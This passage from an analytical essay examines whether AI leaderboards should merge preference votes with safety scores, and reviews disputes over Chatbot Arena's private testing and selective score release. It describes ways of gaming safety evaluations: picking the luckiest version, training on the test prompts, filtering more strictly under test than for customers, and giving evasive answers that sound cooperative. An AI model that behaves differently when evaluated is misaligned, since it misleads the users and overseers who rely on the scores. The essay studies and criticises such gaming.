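Fargento concedes that lying, scheming and committing crimes on a user's behalf are different failures that probably shouldn't share one score, but proposes publishing the average anyway, with an asterisk and a link to the breakdown. On Libra-Leaderboard, for example, readers can expand the safety score and find the test on which the top model did badly. However, the argument for a headline number starts from the observation that most people don't look at the breakdown.

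People also disagree about what a model should refuse, and RefusalBench's ranking changed with the definition of harmless. A merged rating would make every model's rank depend on that disputed definition, even for people who only want help with recipes. Limiting the safety component to harms that nearly everyone condemns, as Artificial Analysis does in its index, avoids most of the dispute, but the score then covers less than the label "safety" implies.

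Finally, a merged rating no longer measures voter preference. It predicts a blend of votes and verdicts that no user experiences, and a 20-point fall could mean that people like the model less or that it has become less safe. Arena found only a weak correlation between preference and factuality and gives this as its reason for adding factuality, since two signals that mostly measure different things give readers more information than one. An opponent of merging would draw the opposite conclusion from the same finding, because adding up two signals loses more information the less they have in common. Both arguments are right, which favours publishing the two scores separately whether or not there is a merged one.

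### Private testing and selective release

The more a rating matters, the more effort developers put into raising it. Singh and colleagues investigated how far this had gone on Chatbot Arena, using data from January 2024 to April 2025 on about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and the team began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in few battles.

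"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some developers could test many unreleased versions of a model under code names and then publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main arena in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 counting the arena for images. Google had ten. The paper found no private versions from academic labs.

Picking the best of many scores raises the result even when the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high. A new model's rating often has a margin of about 21 points either way, which is a standard error of nearly 11, so the highest score would be about 21 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of one of Cohere's image models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked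 between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the gap between the two copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer with 27 attempts can select the score that noise raised most. LMArena had a better case against the simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the simulations, with a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another.

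LMArena estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would give a gain of about 11 points, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. This is compatible with the 21 points above, because the gain depends on how many votes each version had when the developer chose between them. Both gains are larger than the seven points that separated first place from second in November 2026.

Other complaints were about data. Google's models had received an estimated 19.2 percent of all battles and OpenAI's 20.4 percent, giving those companies many real users' prompts. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the gain would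 be the same with human voters. It also said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the total, compared with the 8.8 percent it cited from the paper. The paper's final figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6 percent, which is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said that any provider could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That holds if the version voters like best is also the best version, but Llama 4 gives some reason to doubt this. Arena's team described the Maverick model that Meta entered on the leaderboard as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The team said that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly released version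 to the arena.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy dated 30 April 2026, Arena (2026) marks a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before its release, and removes the mark once it has enough new votes. On 22 November, two Gemini 4 models on the Coding Index had this label. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses the paper's finding that 205 of the 243 models had quietly stopped appearing in battles while only 47 were on the official list.

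Arena did not adopt the paper's two main proposals: publishing every score, including those of private versions, and capping the number of versions, for example at three at a time. Developers can still test several versions, withdraw them and see the results privately. New votes will correct a lucky score, but they won't remove the advantage of a version that a developer chose because it suits Arena's voters, regardless of its other qualities.

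### Gaming a safety component

A safety component would encourage the same selection. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, all of which give harmful answers to 4 percent of requests, and tests each on 400 prompts. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 2.2 percent. If the prompts are public and the grader is known, the developer can repeat this on its own computers as often as it likes, without waiting for human votes. It can also train the model on those prompts and to suit that grader.

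A safety score is easier to game than votes because an arena's prompts change every day and a developer that wants human reactions to a new model has to collect them. Keeping the safety test's prompts private and replacing them regularly would narrow the difference, but a leaderboard would also have to make sure that the developer isn't running a stricter filter for the test than for its customers.

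Combining votes and safety scores into one rating might make some ways of gaming the rankings less attractive. The easiest way to raise a safety score is to refuse more, but that loses votes. A model that complied with harmful requests to please the voters who make them would lose points on safety. Developers would have to find tricks that work on both, such as answers that sound cooperative but leave out the substance, which people prefer to plain refusals. A separate safety leaderboard needs harmless test prompts to get the same protection against excessive refusals.

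The rewards for cheating would also grow. With a 25 percent weight, raising a model's share of safety comparisons from 50 to 60 percent would add about 17 points to its merged rating against an otherwise equal rival, more than twice the gap between Arena's top two models. Fargento admits that gaming a safety score does more damage than gaming a coding score. Users will probably notice if a model codes worse than its score suggests, but they may not find out that a model is less safe than its score suggests until it harms someone. Fargento would still publish the number, because the alternative is private figures that outsiders can't check.
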